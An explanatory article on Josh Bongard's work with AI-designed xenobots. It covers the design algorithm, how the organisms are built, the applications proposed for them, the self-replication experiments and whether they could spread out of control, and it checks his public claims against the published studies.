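# Josh Bongard on the risks and promise of AI-designed living organisms

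## How the organisms are designed and built

Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells, up to about a millimetre across, that move by themselves and often have a shape designed by a computer. The name comes from *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog whose embryos supply the cells. Josh Bongard, one of the four researchers who announced them in January 2020, is a professor of computer science at the University of Vermont. He works in evolutionary robotics, a field in which a program breeds robot bodies in simulation by keeping and altering the good ones, so no engineer has to draw them. Since the announcement, he has spoken publicly about what xenobots might one day do and what could go wrong. How far his claims hold depends largely on how the team makes the organisms and what its experiments measured.

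### The team

Bongard and Sam Kriegman, then his doctoral student, ran the simulations in Vermont. At Tufts University, the biologist Michael Levin directs the Allen Discovery Center, and Douglas Blackiston, a senior scientist there, builds the organisms by hand under a microscope. Their founding paper, *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020), states that all four designed the research and wrote it up, while Kriegman and Blackiston performed it and analysed the data. Bongard therefore speaks as a senior designer of the project who did not do the cell work.

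The collaboration grew out of a project for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Meet the Xenobots, Virtual Creatures Brought to Life* (Sokol, 2020) describes a video call in which Kriegman showed a simulated creature that looked like a squat table and rocked along on its legs. The Vermont group assumed nobody could build it, but Blackiston thought it looked like a clump of cells and bet that he could. Bongard told Sokol that the group was "just dumbfounded" when, two weeks later, Blackiston showed them a picture of a figurine carved from frog skin cells, about the size of a fine grain of salt.

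Bongard acknowledges that other groups had already made machines out of living parts. In *Living Robots, Designed By Computer* (2020), a Science Friday radio interview, he said the advance was that an AI designed them.

### From random bodies to a blueprint

The AI is an evolutionary algorithm, a search program that scores many random designs, deletes the poor ones, alters copies of the good ones and repeats the process. Each design is laid out on a grid of 8 × 8 × 7 positions, and each position can hold a block of passive skin, a block of pulsing heart muscle, or nothing. This allows 3<sup>448</sup> arrangements (about 5.6 × 10<sup>213</sup>), too many for any computer to try.

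For the first experiment the team set a simple goal: get as far as possible across the bottom of a dish. The patent application *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* (2023) reprints the paper's technical supplement and gives the settings. The program began with 50 random bodies. It let each one settle for a second, ran it for ten more, and scored the straight-line distance between where it started and where it finished:

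d = √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²)

The program then made an altered copy of every body, added one new random body, and cut the total from 101 to 50. It favoured bodies that travelled farthest, had little muscle, or came from young lineages. Favouring young lineages stops one early success from crowding out everything else. After 1,000 rounds, the program returned the best body. The team repeated the procedure 100 times from different random starts, and each run took 18 to 22 hours.

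Bongard told Science Friday that the supercomputer tries "billions of different designs", but that figure seems too high for the walkers. Each run produced 51 new bodies a round for 1,000 rounds, so 100 runs made about 5.1 million designs. The team went through this process twice for walking, producing far more designs than anyone could test in a dish.

The team needed a second pass because the first one failed. In the first simulation, the creatures lived on land, the program could finely tune their muscle timing, and they evolved all-muscle bodies that moved in powerful bounds. Real frog tissue sinks in a dish and keeps its underside on the floor. The team therefore put the simulation under water and made each muscle block pulse at a random point in the cycle, since nobody knew how heart cells would coordinate in a new arrangement. The best designs from the second pass touched the floor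 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.7 per cent for those from the first.

The team used two filters to choose which champion to build, and selected the one from run 52. The first filter ranked the champions by how well they kept moving when the team scrambled the muscle timing again. The second removed bodies that Blackiston could not make or that left no room for later additions: those that had gaps too narrow to stay open, mixed skin and muscle in the outer layers, or were more than half muscle.

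### The walker in the dish

Blackiston then built the design from frog tissue. He placed a piece of future heart tissue between two caps of future skin, let the layers heal together for an hour, and carved them with forceps and a hot wire 13 microns thick. Kriegman and colleagues give three hours for the shaping, while Bongard usually says each xenobot takes about four hours. On the radio, Bongard described a different procedure, in which loose cells stick back together while Blackiston guides them into position. The team also used that method, which places the cells more precisely, but layering yields roughly ten times as many organisms in the same time, and the movement tests used organisms made by layering.

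A finished walker contains about 5,000 cells, according to the supplement. Press figures vary widely, and the 20,000 on Science Friday's web page is four times too high. The walker has no mouth or gut and gets its energy from the yolk already in its cells. Kriegman and colleagues say the yolk lasts "days or weeks", while Bongard said seven days in *Team Builds First Living Robots*, the University of Vermont press release that accompanied the paper.

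Bongard said on Science Friday that "in many cases, lo and behold", the physical xenobot moved exactly as the computer had predicted. The published test was narrower. The team built six copies of a single design and checked whether each moved forward rather than backward, left or right. Five clearly did. The sixth moved forward only barely, so the team cautiously counted it as a failure. If each copy had a one-in-four chance of moving forward, at least five of the six would do so by luck about once in 200 such tests (p = 0.0046). The result is therefore probably real, but it covers only the direction of movement for one design, so it doesn't show what share of the computer's designs would work.

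Turning the walkers over gave the better evidence. Upside down, the simulated body barely moved, and only one of the six living walkers travelled any appreciable distance. The cells and the dish were the same, but a different part of the body was pushing against the floor.

The built organisms matched their blueprints less closely in shape. When the team laid images of a built organism over its blueprint, the worst mismatch averaged 323 microns, or 38 per cent of the organism's largest diameter.

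Bongard told Science Friday that one of the team's favourite designs was a hollow one he calls the "cage bot". Some of the bodies bred for walking had evolved a hole through the middle, which reduced drag in the water, and the team noticed that the hole could hold a pellet. The team then made carrying a separate goal. At first it rewarded the distance the object travelled and ended the trial if the object sank into the simulated floor. The object was so light that it could touch the floor without sinking in, so the program bred bodies that dragged it. Bodies that carried the object evolved only after the team required tissue all the way round it.

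This is the design behind Bongard's early remarks about drug delivery. Blackiston built the hollow shape without muscle, and the carrying happened only in simulation, though a listener could easily have thought that a living cage bot had carried something.

### From walking to swimming

Frog skin of this kind normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that move fluid along its surface. For the 2020 walkers, the team suppressed the cilia by injecting the donor embryos with messenger RNA that stops ciliated cells from forming. The injection does not edit the frog's genes, so Bongard's phrase "genetically unmodified" is accurate. According to the supplement, in preliminary trials every organism with cilia moved, in unpredictable directions and at unpredictable speeds. A walker with cilia might therefore have seemed to confirm its design when only the cilia were moving it. Swimming was also hard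 to simulate.

In March 2021, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues published *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, which describes xenobots that swim in a coordinated way using the cilia on their surface, previously a nuisance. These xenobots need no heart muscle and, in the basic version, no carving. The University of Vermont's *Scientists Create Next Generation Living Robots* contrasts the "top down" surgery of 2020 with a "bottom up" method in which the cells assemble a body themselves, and describes the swimmers as faster and longer-lived than the walkers. Quanta Magazine also highlighted the self-assembly in *Cells Form Into ‘Xenobots’ on Their Own* (2021).

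The walker's shape came from an algorithm, but the basic swimmer is a ball because loose frog cells form balls. The swimmer is therefore a xenobot but not, strictly, a computer-designed organism. Later in 2021, the team used the algorithm again to search for shapes that would help swimmers gather loose cells into copies of themselves, and arrived at a C, like Pac-Man with an open mouth.

### "The shape is, in essence, the program"

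"The shape is, in essence, the program," Bongard told CNN's Hunt of the C-shape, in *World's first living robots can now reproduce, scientists say*. He meant it fairly literally. A conventional robot has a body and separate code that controls it. A xenobot has no code, nerves or remote control. Its muscle or cilia run on their own, and the shape of its body determines where their pushing takes it, so a designer who wants different behaviour changes the shape.

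The upside-down walkers support his view, and so does the way the walkers evolved. Muscle timing was fixed at random, so the algorithm could improve a body only by rearranging its tissue, and it still found bodies that travelled. But a program of this sort is very limited. A xenobot cannot take new instructions once it is carved, and Kriegman has described xenobot movement as consistent with bundles of motors firing blindly, without sensing or correcting anything. Blackiston compares the muscle and cilia to windup toys.

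Bongard has described xenobots in several ways, and he consistently enjoys how hard they are to classify. In the January 2020 University of Vermont release, he called the xenobot "neither a traditional robot nor a known species of animal". By November 2021 he was calling it both a robot and an organism. He told Hunt that what makes something a robot is less its material than what it does, "which is act on its own on behalf of people", and that a xenobot is also "clearly an organism" because it consists of unmodified frog cells. A few weeks later, when the Vermont newspaper Seven Days asked whether xenobots were a new life-form, he declined to say because he was not a biologist.

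### The biologists' objection

Blackiston told Seven Days that the team's vocabulary had "enraged" some of his colleagues in developmental biology. They complained, largely on social media, that the team had given a new name to an old preparation. Biologists have known for decades that if a researcher cuts the top off an early frog embryo, the piece, called an animal cap, matures into a ball of skin with cilia that push it through the water. These critics argue that the team didn't engineer anything and that calling the result a "robot" is marketing.

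The four replied in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston and colleagues, 2022), an essay for the journal *Soft Robotics* first posted that year. They replied separately because they do not agree. Blackiston concedes that the simplest swimmers are animal caps, and he claims no discovery about how they move. He avoids the word "xenobot", prefers "biomachine", and does not consider these biomachines organisms by any definition. He does defend "robot", arguing that roboticists define one by its rational design, its autonomy and its ability to do work that people specify, whatever the material. Even so, he expects the designs to qualify properly as robots only when they can sense and respond to their surroundings.

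For Kriegman, a piece of an animal is not a robot, but pieces that someone has combined and shaped to produce a chosen behaviour are. Levin holds that xenobots are both engineered and natural, because the engineer frees the cells from the embryo and they do the rest. Bongard attacks dichotomies, including the old distinction in computing between the tape that holds the instructions and the machine that reads them. He says "the shape is the tape" because he can find no such division in a self-replicating xenobot.

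That slogan does not answer the biologists' objection, which is strong against the plain swimming ball because nobody designed the ball and it does what such tissue was already known to do. Davies, a biologist who had co-written a review with Levin, made much the same point to Scientific American about later clusters grown from human cells, saying that a free-floating ball with beating cilia will almost inevitably swim. The objection is weak against the muscle-driven walker, because no frog embryo contains that arrangement of heart and skin, and the walker's movement depended on it.

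Bongard's own definition of a robot also has a weakness, since it requires a robot to act on behalf of people. Kriegman writes in the same essay that xenobots are not yet useful and "cannot solve any problems at all."

### Where Bongard speaks, and where others do

Press coverage often doesn't distinguish among the four researchers, so it matters which of them is speaking. The January 2020 Science Friday interview, which runs twelve minutes and has no other guest, is the fullest early source for Bongard's own views. The programme covered xenobots again in December 2021, after the replication paper.

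CNN's first report, which survives as KVIA's *Meet the xenobot*, quotes Bongard from the university's press release and takes its reassurances from the study and the team's website. In CNN's second report, Hunt quotes Bongard on shape and robots but credits the statements about containment to "the researchers." Sokol's April 2020 *New York Times* article quotes Bongard only on his astonishment at the first figurine. The article's remarks on ethics, which people sometimes attribute to the team, are Levin's.

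The Seven Days interview is the most personal of the later interviews. Scientific American's *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New 'Animal Robot'* is the transcript of a film in which all four researchers speak under their own names. In it, Bongard says that uncontrolled self-replication would be dangerous. The team's list of coverage, Computer-designed organisms' *Press*, also includes a BBC World Service interview with Bongard and a separate one with Blackiston.

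## The medical and environmental uses he foresees

When the host of Science Friday asked in January 2020 what practical use a xenobot could have, Bongard said it was hard to say where the technology would go, but that the team had identified two potential applications. The first was environmental clean-up. The programme ran out of time before he named the second, which Kriegman and colleagues give as drug delivery. Over the next two years he also suggested inspection work. He has said much less about medicine than his colleagues at Tufts have, although articles often don't distinguish his predictions from theirs.

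### Herding microplastics

Bongard's best-known proposal is to release very large swarms of xenobots into waterways to gather microplastics, plastic fragments so small that people struggle to filter them out. He told Science Friday that the xenobots would act like "little small sheepdogs", herding the fragments into masses that boats and nets could scoop up. He would use living cells because machines made of metal and plastic degrade, especially fast in saltwater, and add to the pollution they are supposed to remove, whereas a xenobot is fully biodegradable. Blackiston likewise told Seven Days that a conventional robot that breaks down leaves batteries and heavy metals behind.

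This is a good argument against metal robots, but it doesn't show that xenobots can collect plastic. The evidence for that comes from petri dishes. In BBC Science Focus' *An AI created robots out of living tissue*, Blackiston describes scattering very light dye particles across the bottom of a dish, "like a fine layer of ash or snow." The xenobots pushed them around on the first try and could also push tiny glass beads. According to Tufts University's *Collaborating advances regenerative medicine*, Bongard and Kriegman simulated xenobots under hundreds of thousands of random conditions to find better designs.

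In Science Friday's *Diving Into The Strange World Of Xenobots* (December 2021), Bongard said the xenobots had moved pellets around "like very small bulldozers" and, as Blackiston did, compared them to windup toys. He said the cells might have some agency, but that the team had not investigated it.

The difference between a sheepdog and a windup toy matters outside the dish. A sheepdog watches the flock and takes directions. A windup toy can make piles on a small, flat floor because it keeps bumping into whatever lies there. In a river, plastic drifts at different depths and the current scatters any pile. A swarm that cannot sense plastic would also push sand and plankton as readily as plastic.

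Another problem is that unprotected frog cells would probably die in the ocean, where Bongard's case against metal is strongest. Levin told Grow by Ginkgo (2022) that the xenobots swim in spring water, and the African clawed frog is a freshwater animal. An ocean swarm would need cells from another species. Bongard has said there is no reason to stay with frogs, but nobody has built such a swarm.

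### Toxic and radioactive waste

Bongard told Seven Days in December 2021 that xenobots might also clean up radioactive and other toxic contamination. The case for radioactive cleanup looks weak, because no cell can stop an atom from decaying and a xenobot could at best pick up the material and carry it somewhere. Somebody would then have to retrieve the xenobot within a week or two, before it fell apart and released the material.

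Living cells are better suited to dealing with toxic chemicals, because they can detect many chemicals and break some of them down. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026), from an independent group, argues more generally that cells work naturally in wet, chemically complex places where electronic hardware is hard to keep running for long. In Digital Trends' *Meet the Xenobots* (2021), Levin listed environmental clean-up and sensing among the near-term possibilities, and said the bots can metabolise dangerous chemicals and sense tiny amounts of pollutants.

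The team demonstrated a simpler kind of recording. In Popular Science's *Meet xenobots, tiny machines made out of living parts*, Blackiston describes xenobots that turn permanently from green to red after swimming through blue light. To detect pollution, xenobots would need a receptor for the pollutant, connected to a signal that people could read.

Bongard's algorithm cannot supply that receptor, because it only rearranges blocks of tissue. The website of the Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms (ICDO), which Bongard and Levin lead, says that xenobots might digest toxic waste if "equipped with some extra receptors". *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* describes designing the genetic circuits inside the cells as a major bottleneck, since leaving out one necessary module makes the whole design incomplete. Bongard told Grow by Ginkgo that he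 would rather see how far AI and ordinary frog cells can go before adding nanoparticles or genetic modification. That order is sensible for research, but it postpones much of the work needed for chemical clean-up.

### Inspecting places that are hard to reach

When Grow by Ginkgo asked in March 2022 where millimetre-sized robots could be useful, Bongard replied, "Inspection tasks, basically." He suggested using them to inspect plant roots in vertical farms and hydroponic systems (which grow crops in water without soil), cultured meat as it grows, and underwater vents and filters. His model was the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which he called the most commercially successful robot. He attributed its success to its ability to get under couches.

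Small size is an advantage for these uses. Levin explained in the same interview that the inside of a xenobot starts to die for lack of oxygen if the xenobot is larger than about a millimetre. Bongard did not think this limit mattered much for robotics, where engineers have long wanted machines that fit into such places.

Inspection is also easier than clean-up, because a hydroponic tank is enclosed, holds fresh water and might need only a few xenobots. Xenobots have already swum through tubes, according to the UVM Foundation's *Xenobot Research*, and the colour change gives a crude record of where they have been. But to inspect a tank, they would have to reach the right place and return with usable information. A Roomba has sensors and steering, whereas Bongard told Digital Trends in 2021 that how to control the bots remained "a complete mystery".

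Blackiston suggests drawing xenobots to a particular wavelength of light, which would also help people collect them afterwards. Engineers at MIT have used light to drive a different sort of machine, a soft robot with living muscle that flaps through water in response to flashes (MIT News, *Powered by muscle cells, a paper-thin robot swims through watery maze*, 2026). A xenobot that inspects a filter on command would still be new.

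### Drug delivery and human cells

Bongard made his clearest medical forecast in a December 2021 Science Friday interview, saying it might become possible "in the not too distant future" to make biobots, or biological robots, from human cells and explore medical applications. He later told BBC Science Focus that frog and human cells diverged fairly recently in evolutionary terms, which suggested to him that the approach should work with human cells too. Human cells are attractive because they would be compatible with the patient's body. Blackiston told Digital Trends that a biobot made from a patient's own stem cells could deliver a drug or help repair an injury, and the body would then clear it away.

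The evidence for drug delivery by xenobots is thin. The hollow "cage bot" carried an object only in simulation. A real delivery vehicle would also have to find the diseased tissue and release its cargo, and xenobots cannot yet steer to a target. Their size, though useful in a fish tank, is a handicap in the bloodstream because the smallest blood vessels are about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. On its website, the ICDO nevertheless imagines xenobots travelling through the body to deliver medicines, identify cancer and scrape plaque from arteries.

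Levin has a different medical application in mind, one that he told Grow by Ginkgo "has nothing to do with the bots themselves." He wants to learn how groups of cells decide what to build, so that doctors could prompt a body to regrow a hand or an organ. He gave the example of an experiment in which his team treated frogs for the first 24 hours after they lost a leg, then left them alone for a year and a half while the leg regrew. For this purpose xenobots are a research tool, and the work could succeed without ever putting one in a patient.

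The ICDO website makes the same distinction, crediting Levin with seeing "enormous potential" in regenerative medicine and Bongard with seeing a course correction for robotics. The institute's goals include limb regeneration, so Bongard has endorsed it, but Levin made the detailed predictions.

### Anthrobots

Levin's laboratory made motile biobots from human cells within two years of Bongard's forecast. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) call them Anthrobots in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, which Bongard did not co-write. Each one starts as a single cell from the lining of an adult's airway (bronchial in the paper, though news reports often say tracheal). The cell multiplies in a gel for two weeks and forms a ball with cilia on the inside. The team then dissolves the gel and moves the ball to watery liquid in a dish it cannot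 stick to. Over the next week or so, the ball turns inside out, bringing the cilia to the surface, and may begin to swim.

Anthrobots are 30 to 500 microns wide, swim at 5 to 50 microns a second and live for 45 to 60 days, several times longer than a xenobot. But about half of the 2,281 that the team tracked for three weeks never moved, even though most of those had cilia.

The medical interest in Anthrobots comes from a wound experiment. Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a sheet of human neurons in a dish, scratched a gap in it, and bridged the gap with a cluster of Anthrobots. Neurons grew back across the gap beneath the cluster, but not where Anthrobots were absent. The team had not altered the Anthrobots' genes or loaded them with a drug, and does not know how they caused the repair.

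This is the most striking medical result from any of these biobots, and it is surprising because the cells normally line an airway. It is still a long way from treating an injury. The neurons lay in a single layer, with no blood supply, immune system or scar tissue, and the researchers chose where to place the Anthrobots. The experiment did not test whether Anthrobots could find a wound or help in a living animal. The Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells* calls the discovery a "starting point" for new therapies.

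Later studies have mostly been about biology. In June 2025, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* followed how Anthrobots develop and age, and still described sensing and delivery inside the body as potential uses. In February 2026, *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* introduced "neurobots", frog biobots with nerve cells inside. To make one, the researchers place a clump of future nerve cells in the middle of a piece of frog embryo during the roughly 30 minutes it takes to close into a ball. According to the Wyss Institute's *Toward autonomous self organizing biological robots with a nervous system*, the neurons extend towards one another and towards cells on the surface.

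In January 2020, Bongard told Science Friday that the team might eventually add neural tissue so that xenobots could "act more intelligently." Neurobots have this tissue, but they don't yet use it to do a useful job.

### Building them, and understanding them

Bongard mentions manufacturing more than any other obstacle. In January 2020 he said the team had automated the design of xenobots but not their construction. In December 2021 he said he wanted "biofabrication facilities" that could print the AI's designs.

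Blackiston, who builds xenobots with forceps, told BBC Science Focus that he was making 30 to 40 a week. At that rate he would need 500 to 600 years to make a million, and each would last only a week or two. The microplastics plan therefore depends on machines that can build xenobots, or on xenobots that can copy themselves.

The team has considered adapting 3D bioprinters, which print living cells instead of ink. Levin and Bongard received $8.3 million in US federal funding to develop scalable manufacturing, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*. In April 2025, *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* described researchers still making even the simplest xenobots by hand. Black (2025), in *Harnessing A.I. hallucination*, reports that carving takes four hours, the same figure Bongard gave earlier.

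Anthrobots avoid this bottleneck because they grow in large numbers side by side, but no algorithm designs their shape. *AggreBots*, a September 2025 paper, describes an intermediate approach in which researchers join modules of ciliated tissue in a chosen arrangement. If that approach scales up, it could restore some control over design without hours of carving.

Bongard's other obstacle is understanding the AI's designs. He told BBC Science Focus that the AI is "learning more and more about biology" as it designs machines, and that a key task is to get it to explain this to "us poor humans". In 2025 he described the designs to Black as "immune to human interpretation".

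Both remarks are a little misleading about the program that bred the walkers, which contains no explicit theory of biology. Its results are the winning shapes, and people have to work out why those shapes succeed. Sometimes they can, as with the hole in some of the walkers. When they can't, it is hard to predict what a body that works in a dish will do in a river or a patient.

### Whether anything has left the laboratory

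As of late 2026, none of these uses appears to have left the laboratory. GESDA's *Xenobots and computer-designed organisms*, an account from the Tufts side written around 2022, acknowledged that xenobots could not carry out arbitrary practical tasks. It described biosensors as an expected early use and medical use as "likely many years away". The papers from 2025 and 2026 report laboratory work, with no tests in the field or in patients.

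Bongard now has a commercial stake in changing that, since he and Levin co-founded Fauna Systems, which wants to sell xenobot services to industry. Its then chief executive, Eugene Durenard, told The Innovator that the company was exploring swarms to detect PFAS, the industrial pollutants known as "forever chemicals". A xenobot that found a molecule would alert others, amplifying a faint signal. Durenard also proposed letting biobots swim through a blood sample and bind to cancer cells. This seems a more realistic medical goal than sending them through an artery, since the sample could sit in a dish.

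Fauna Systems' *Our Mission*, a web page from 2025, lists cleaning bacteria out of a fish pond among the things biobots can do, but gives no experiment to support it. By April 2026 the company was more careful. Its *Consider the sheepdog* revives Bongard's old comparison and says the company is building systems that "may eventually" work in a similar way.

Bongard's own recent statements are mostly about science. In December 2021 he compared xenobots to microscopes because they might help researchers see how cells communicate and what goes wrong in cancer. In an October 2025 Bluesky post announcing a new paper, Bongard (2025) wrote that information flows within a xenobot resemble those in adult human brains, but he mentioned no application. He told Black the same year that xenobots are "a [new] way of doing technology", in which engineers build with parts that can heal and replicate themselves.

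## Self-replication and whether the organisms could spread out of control

When the host of Science Friday suggested in January 2020 that xenobots could not reproduce, Bongard agreed that they "definitely cannot reproduce on their own." He said they were mixtures of skin and heart muscle, with no reproductive organs. Later in the interview he added that they were unlikely to get out of control because they involved no genetic engineering. Blackiston instead cited sterility as a safety advantage, telling Digital Trends in 2021 that, from a safety standpoint, the inability to reproduce was "a feature and not a defect".

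In November 2021 the team reported that xenobots could copy themselves. This does not strictly contradict Bongard, because he had been talking about the muscle-driven walkers, and the swimmers made the copies. But it shows that his reason was a poor one, since the swimmers have no reproductive organs either and copy themselves by pushing loose cells together.

### Twelve parents and a dish of loose cells

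In earlier experiments, swimmers had pushed dye particles and beads into heaps, and the team wondered what the swimmers would do with loose frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) report that the result was kinematic self-replication, which means making copies by moving loose parts together, not by growing and dividing or bearing young.

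The researchers put 12 round xenobots, each of about 3,000 cells, into a dish six centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose cells from day-old frog embryos. They left the dish alone for 20 hours with the lamps off, because heat from the lamps stirred the water. The xenobots swam and pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Frog cells stick to one another, and a pile of at least about 50 cells pulled itself into a ball, grew cilia over about five days and began to swim. On Science Friday in December 2021, Bongard said the dish held nine parent xenobots, but nine is the number in the computer simulation.

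When the team watched loose cells in dishes without parents, no offspring formed at any density, so the parents' swimming does produce the copies. But the process needed a lot of human help. After each round, the researchers moved the offspring to a clean dish, washed away stray cells and waited five or six days for them to mature. They then picked the 12 largest and put them among fresh loose cells.

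Even with this help, the copying soon stopped. In four of five trials the round xenobots produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring were smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

### What the C-shape added

The team then used its evolutionary algorithm to look for parents that could keep the process going. The program tested each shape as a swarm of nine in a simulated dish and scored it by

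f = s/p + g

where g is the number of generations the swarm achieved, s is the size of the last round's largest pile, and p is the size a pile needs to become an organism. The fraction rewards a swarm for coming close to another generation. The best shape that Blackiston could build was a C, whose mouth catches loose cells and holds them together as it moves.

In three trials, C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations. The two-generation trial ended early because of a fungal infection. There were only eight trials across both shapes, but the difference between the shapes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The round parents' best trial also had the densest supply of loose cells, yet C-shaped parents produced more generations with a less dense supply.

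Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) reports that the C-shape replicated for "at least five generations". That is one more than the paper's maximum, perhaps because someone counted the hand-built parents as a generation.

The offspring of a C-shaped xenobot are not C-shaped, because loose cells settle into a ball. The design therefore lasts for one generation, and its benefit is that the first balls are bigger. This matters for manufacturing, which Bongard considers a main obstacle to using xenobots. According to Tufts Now, self-copying "changes the game" because hand-built xenobots could make hundreds or thousands of copies. So far they have made a dwindling supply of plain balls, the only kind of xenobot that doesn't need carving.

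### Whether it counts as replication

John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected that the xenobots were not making true copies. According to Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, he thought the team had merely found a better way to get moving clusters of cells to gather other cells into smaller clusters. He also blamed the team's loose terminology for some of the exaggerated headlines.

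Bongard told Grow by Ginkgo that the team tried to avoid the word "reproduction" in the paper because "replication" was less controversial. He defended "replication" by citing John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out in the 1940s how a machine might copy itself. Von Neumann expected such a machine to collect raw materials from its surroundings and assemble them, much as xenobots do. In the same interview, Levin acknowledged that xenobots are not a biological lineage, because they lack strong heredity, but said that they "definitely do make copies of themselves."

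Timmer is right about the C-shapes, which never produce another C. "Replication" is a fair word for the round xenobots, since these swimming balls make smaller balls that also swim. Von Neumann's theory supports only part of Bongard's case. His machine also carried a blueprint and copied it for its offspring. A parent xenobot only pushes cells together, and the cells form the offspring on their own. Kriegman and colleagues acknowledge that xenobots have no clear counterpart to the blueprint.

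The team was less careful with its wording outside the paper. The University of Vermont press release announced "an entirely new form of biological reproduction", although the researchers had tried to avoid the word "reproduction".

### The "moral imperative"

The announcement came during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many people asked why anyone would want to make a living thing that copies itself. Bongard told Science Friday that their apprehension was part of the reason for the work. He argued that society does not know how to control things that replicate, and is not very good at slowing bad ones such as COVID or spreading useful things such as vaccines faster. He said in the University of Vermont release that "we have a moral imperative" to learn when people can "control it, direct it, douse it, exaggerate it."

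He also said in the release that xenobots "are not what keep me awake at night." Instead, he named the next pandemic, ecosystem damage from pollution, and climate change as dangers. That ranking is reasonable for organisms that die out within four generations. But those larger dangers justify studying xenobots only if the work helps with them.

Lessons from frog cells are unlikely to carry over to viruses. A virus passes on genetic instructions with occasional errors, so natural selection can make it better at spreading, whereas a xenobot passes on no such instructions. COVID's spread also depended on immunity and on how people mixed, neither of which exists in a dish of frog cells. Most vaccines do not copy themselves, so getting them to people faster depends mainly on factories, deliveries and persuasion. Kriegman and colleagues themselves group viruses with organisms that replicate by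 growth, not with xenobots.

Xenobots and viruses both stop replicating when the raw material runs out, or when each round leaves too few viable copies. But epidemiologists already knew this about viruses. To support Bongard's argument, the xenobot work would have to reveal a new principle that also held for other replicators. The team did not look for one in the 2021 experiments. They changed the parents' shape and the density of loose cells, mostly to get more replication, so they learned more about how to "exaggerate it" than how to "douse it".

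Bongard also argues in the release, without relying on a resemblance between frog cells and viruses, that people should be able to tell an AI what a biological tool should do and get one quickly, because "the speed at which we can produce solutions matters deeply." Levin made a more modest case in Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021), calling xenobots a safe way to practise "being less surprised by things." The project's history supports him. In less than two years, and without changing a gene, the team went from saying that xenobots could not reproduce to watching them replicate.

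### Exponential utility

Bongard hopes self-replication will bring what he calls "exponential utility". BBC Science Focus explains that a technology has this quality if it becomes more useful as it spreads. Examples include vaccines, cleaning up the environment and putting out forest fires. None of these spreads by itself, so a self-replicating carrier could help.

Kriegman and colleagues tested the idea by simulating C-shaped xenobots in a dish with two power sources, four lights, loose sticky wires and loose cells. The xenobots pushed the wires around at random, occasionally connecting a light to a power source. After a set time, the program divided the offspring between two new dishes, each with another unfinished circuit, and started again. A line ended when a dish produced no offspring.

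After 50 rounds of splitting, the xenobots had switched on 5,024 lights. The total closely followed the curve

2.7x² − 43x + 182.4

where x is the number of rounds. This growth is quadratic, not exponential: the total rises faster and faster, but it does not keep doubling at regular intervals. The result is still impressive beside a single robot arm that lights all four lights in one dish per round, which would reach 200. A hundred such arms would stay ahead of the xenobots until about round 164, if the curve held that long.

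The simulation made replication easier in other ways. The program topped up the loose cells every 3.5 simulated seconds and kept the parents working through five of these periods. If each period stands for a real round of replication, which takes about a week, real parents would have died long before the fifth.

The supply of loose cells would also have to grow faster and faster. Kriegman and colleagues think frogs could provide these cells, since one female can produce thousands of eggs a day and frogs breed. But someone would have to keep the frogs, take the embryos apart and deliver the cells. The researchers concede that even quadratic growth may be impossible in practice.

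The benefit and the danger both come from the ability to spread without help. Kirstin Petersen, a Cornell University engineer who studies groups of robots, told Science News that robots that copy themselves are an important step towards systems that can operate without humans. Xenobots still need humans to feed them and move them to clean dishes, which limits their usefulness but also keeps them safe.

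### What would stop them from spreading

The strongest safeguard is that xenobots need loose frog cells to replicate. Bongard told Science Friday that xenobots stop replicating if nobody supplies these cells. A pond may contain many frog embryos, but their cells are stuck together. To separate them, the team cuts off the top of each embryo, soaks it in a solution without calcium or magnesium, removes the outer layer and breaks up the rest with a pipette. In Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* (2022), Blackiston says that xenobots could replicate in the wild only if a pond held "an impossible amount of frog stem cells".

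This safeguard would fail if a later version could build copies from something common outdoors. Kriegman and colleagues list this among the improvements that automated design might bring, suggesting that replicators could "feed on more atomic materials", meaning simpler ingredients. The 2021 xenobots were far from being able to do this.

Xenobots' lack of heredity also makes them less likely to spread out of control. A xenobot that was unusually good at copying itself could not pass the advantage on, so natural selection has little to act on. An article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project calls Darwinian systems "inherently dangerous" and describes biological machines that do a job and then expire as valuable. Today's xenobots fit that description. But Kriegman and colleagues hope to design swarms whose offspring have chosen shapes and behaviours, and offspring that resembled their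 parents could begin to evolve.

The limited supply of yolk is a weaker safeguard than it seems. It sustains a swimming xenobot for 10 to 14 days, and the water in the dish contains no food. Levin told Grow by Ginkgo that the xenobots might stop replicating because they run out of energy, and that if the team fed them, "which we do know how to do", they might go on "in perpetuity." Bongard added that giving them more loose cells had helped a bit, with diminishing returns.

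However, energy may not be what limits replication. The parents work for only 20 hours, in the middle of their lives, and their offspring form from embryo cells that contain their own yolk. Feeding xenobots might therefore extend their lives without producing more generations. The yolk limits how long each xenobot lives but not how long a line of them could continue, since every generation would start with a full supply of yolk if there were enough loose cells.

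Biodegradability does even less to prevent spreading. "When they're done with their job after seven days, they're just dead skin cells," Bongard said in The Robot Report. That is an advantage over metal and plastic, but bacteria and invasive weeds are also biodegradable, and they still multiply while they are alive.

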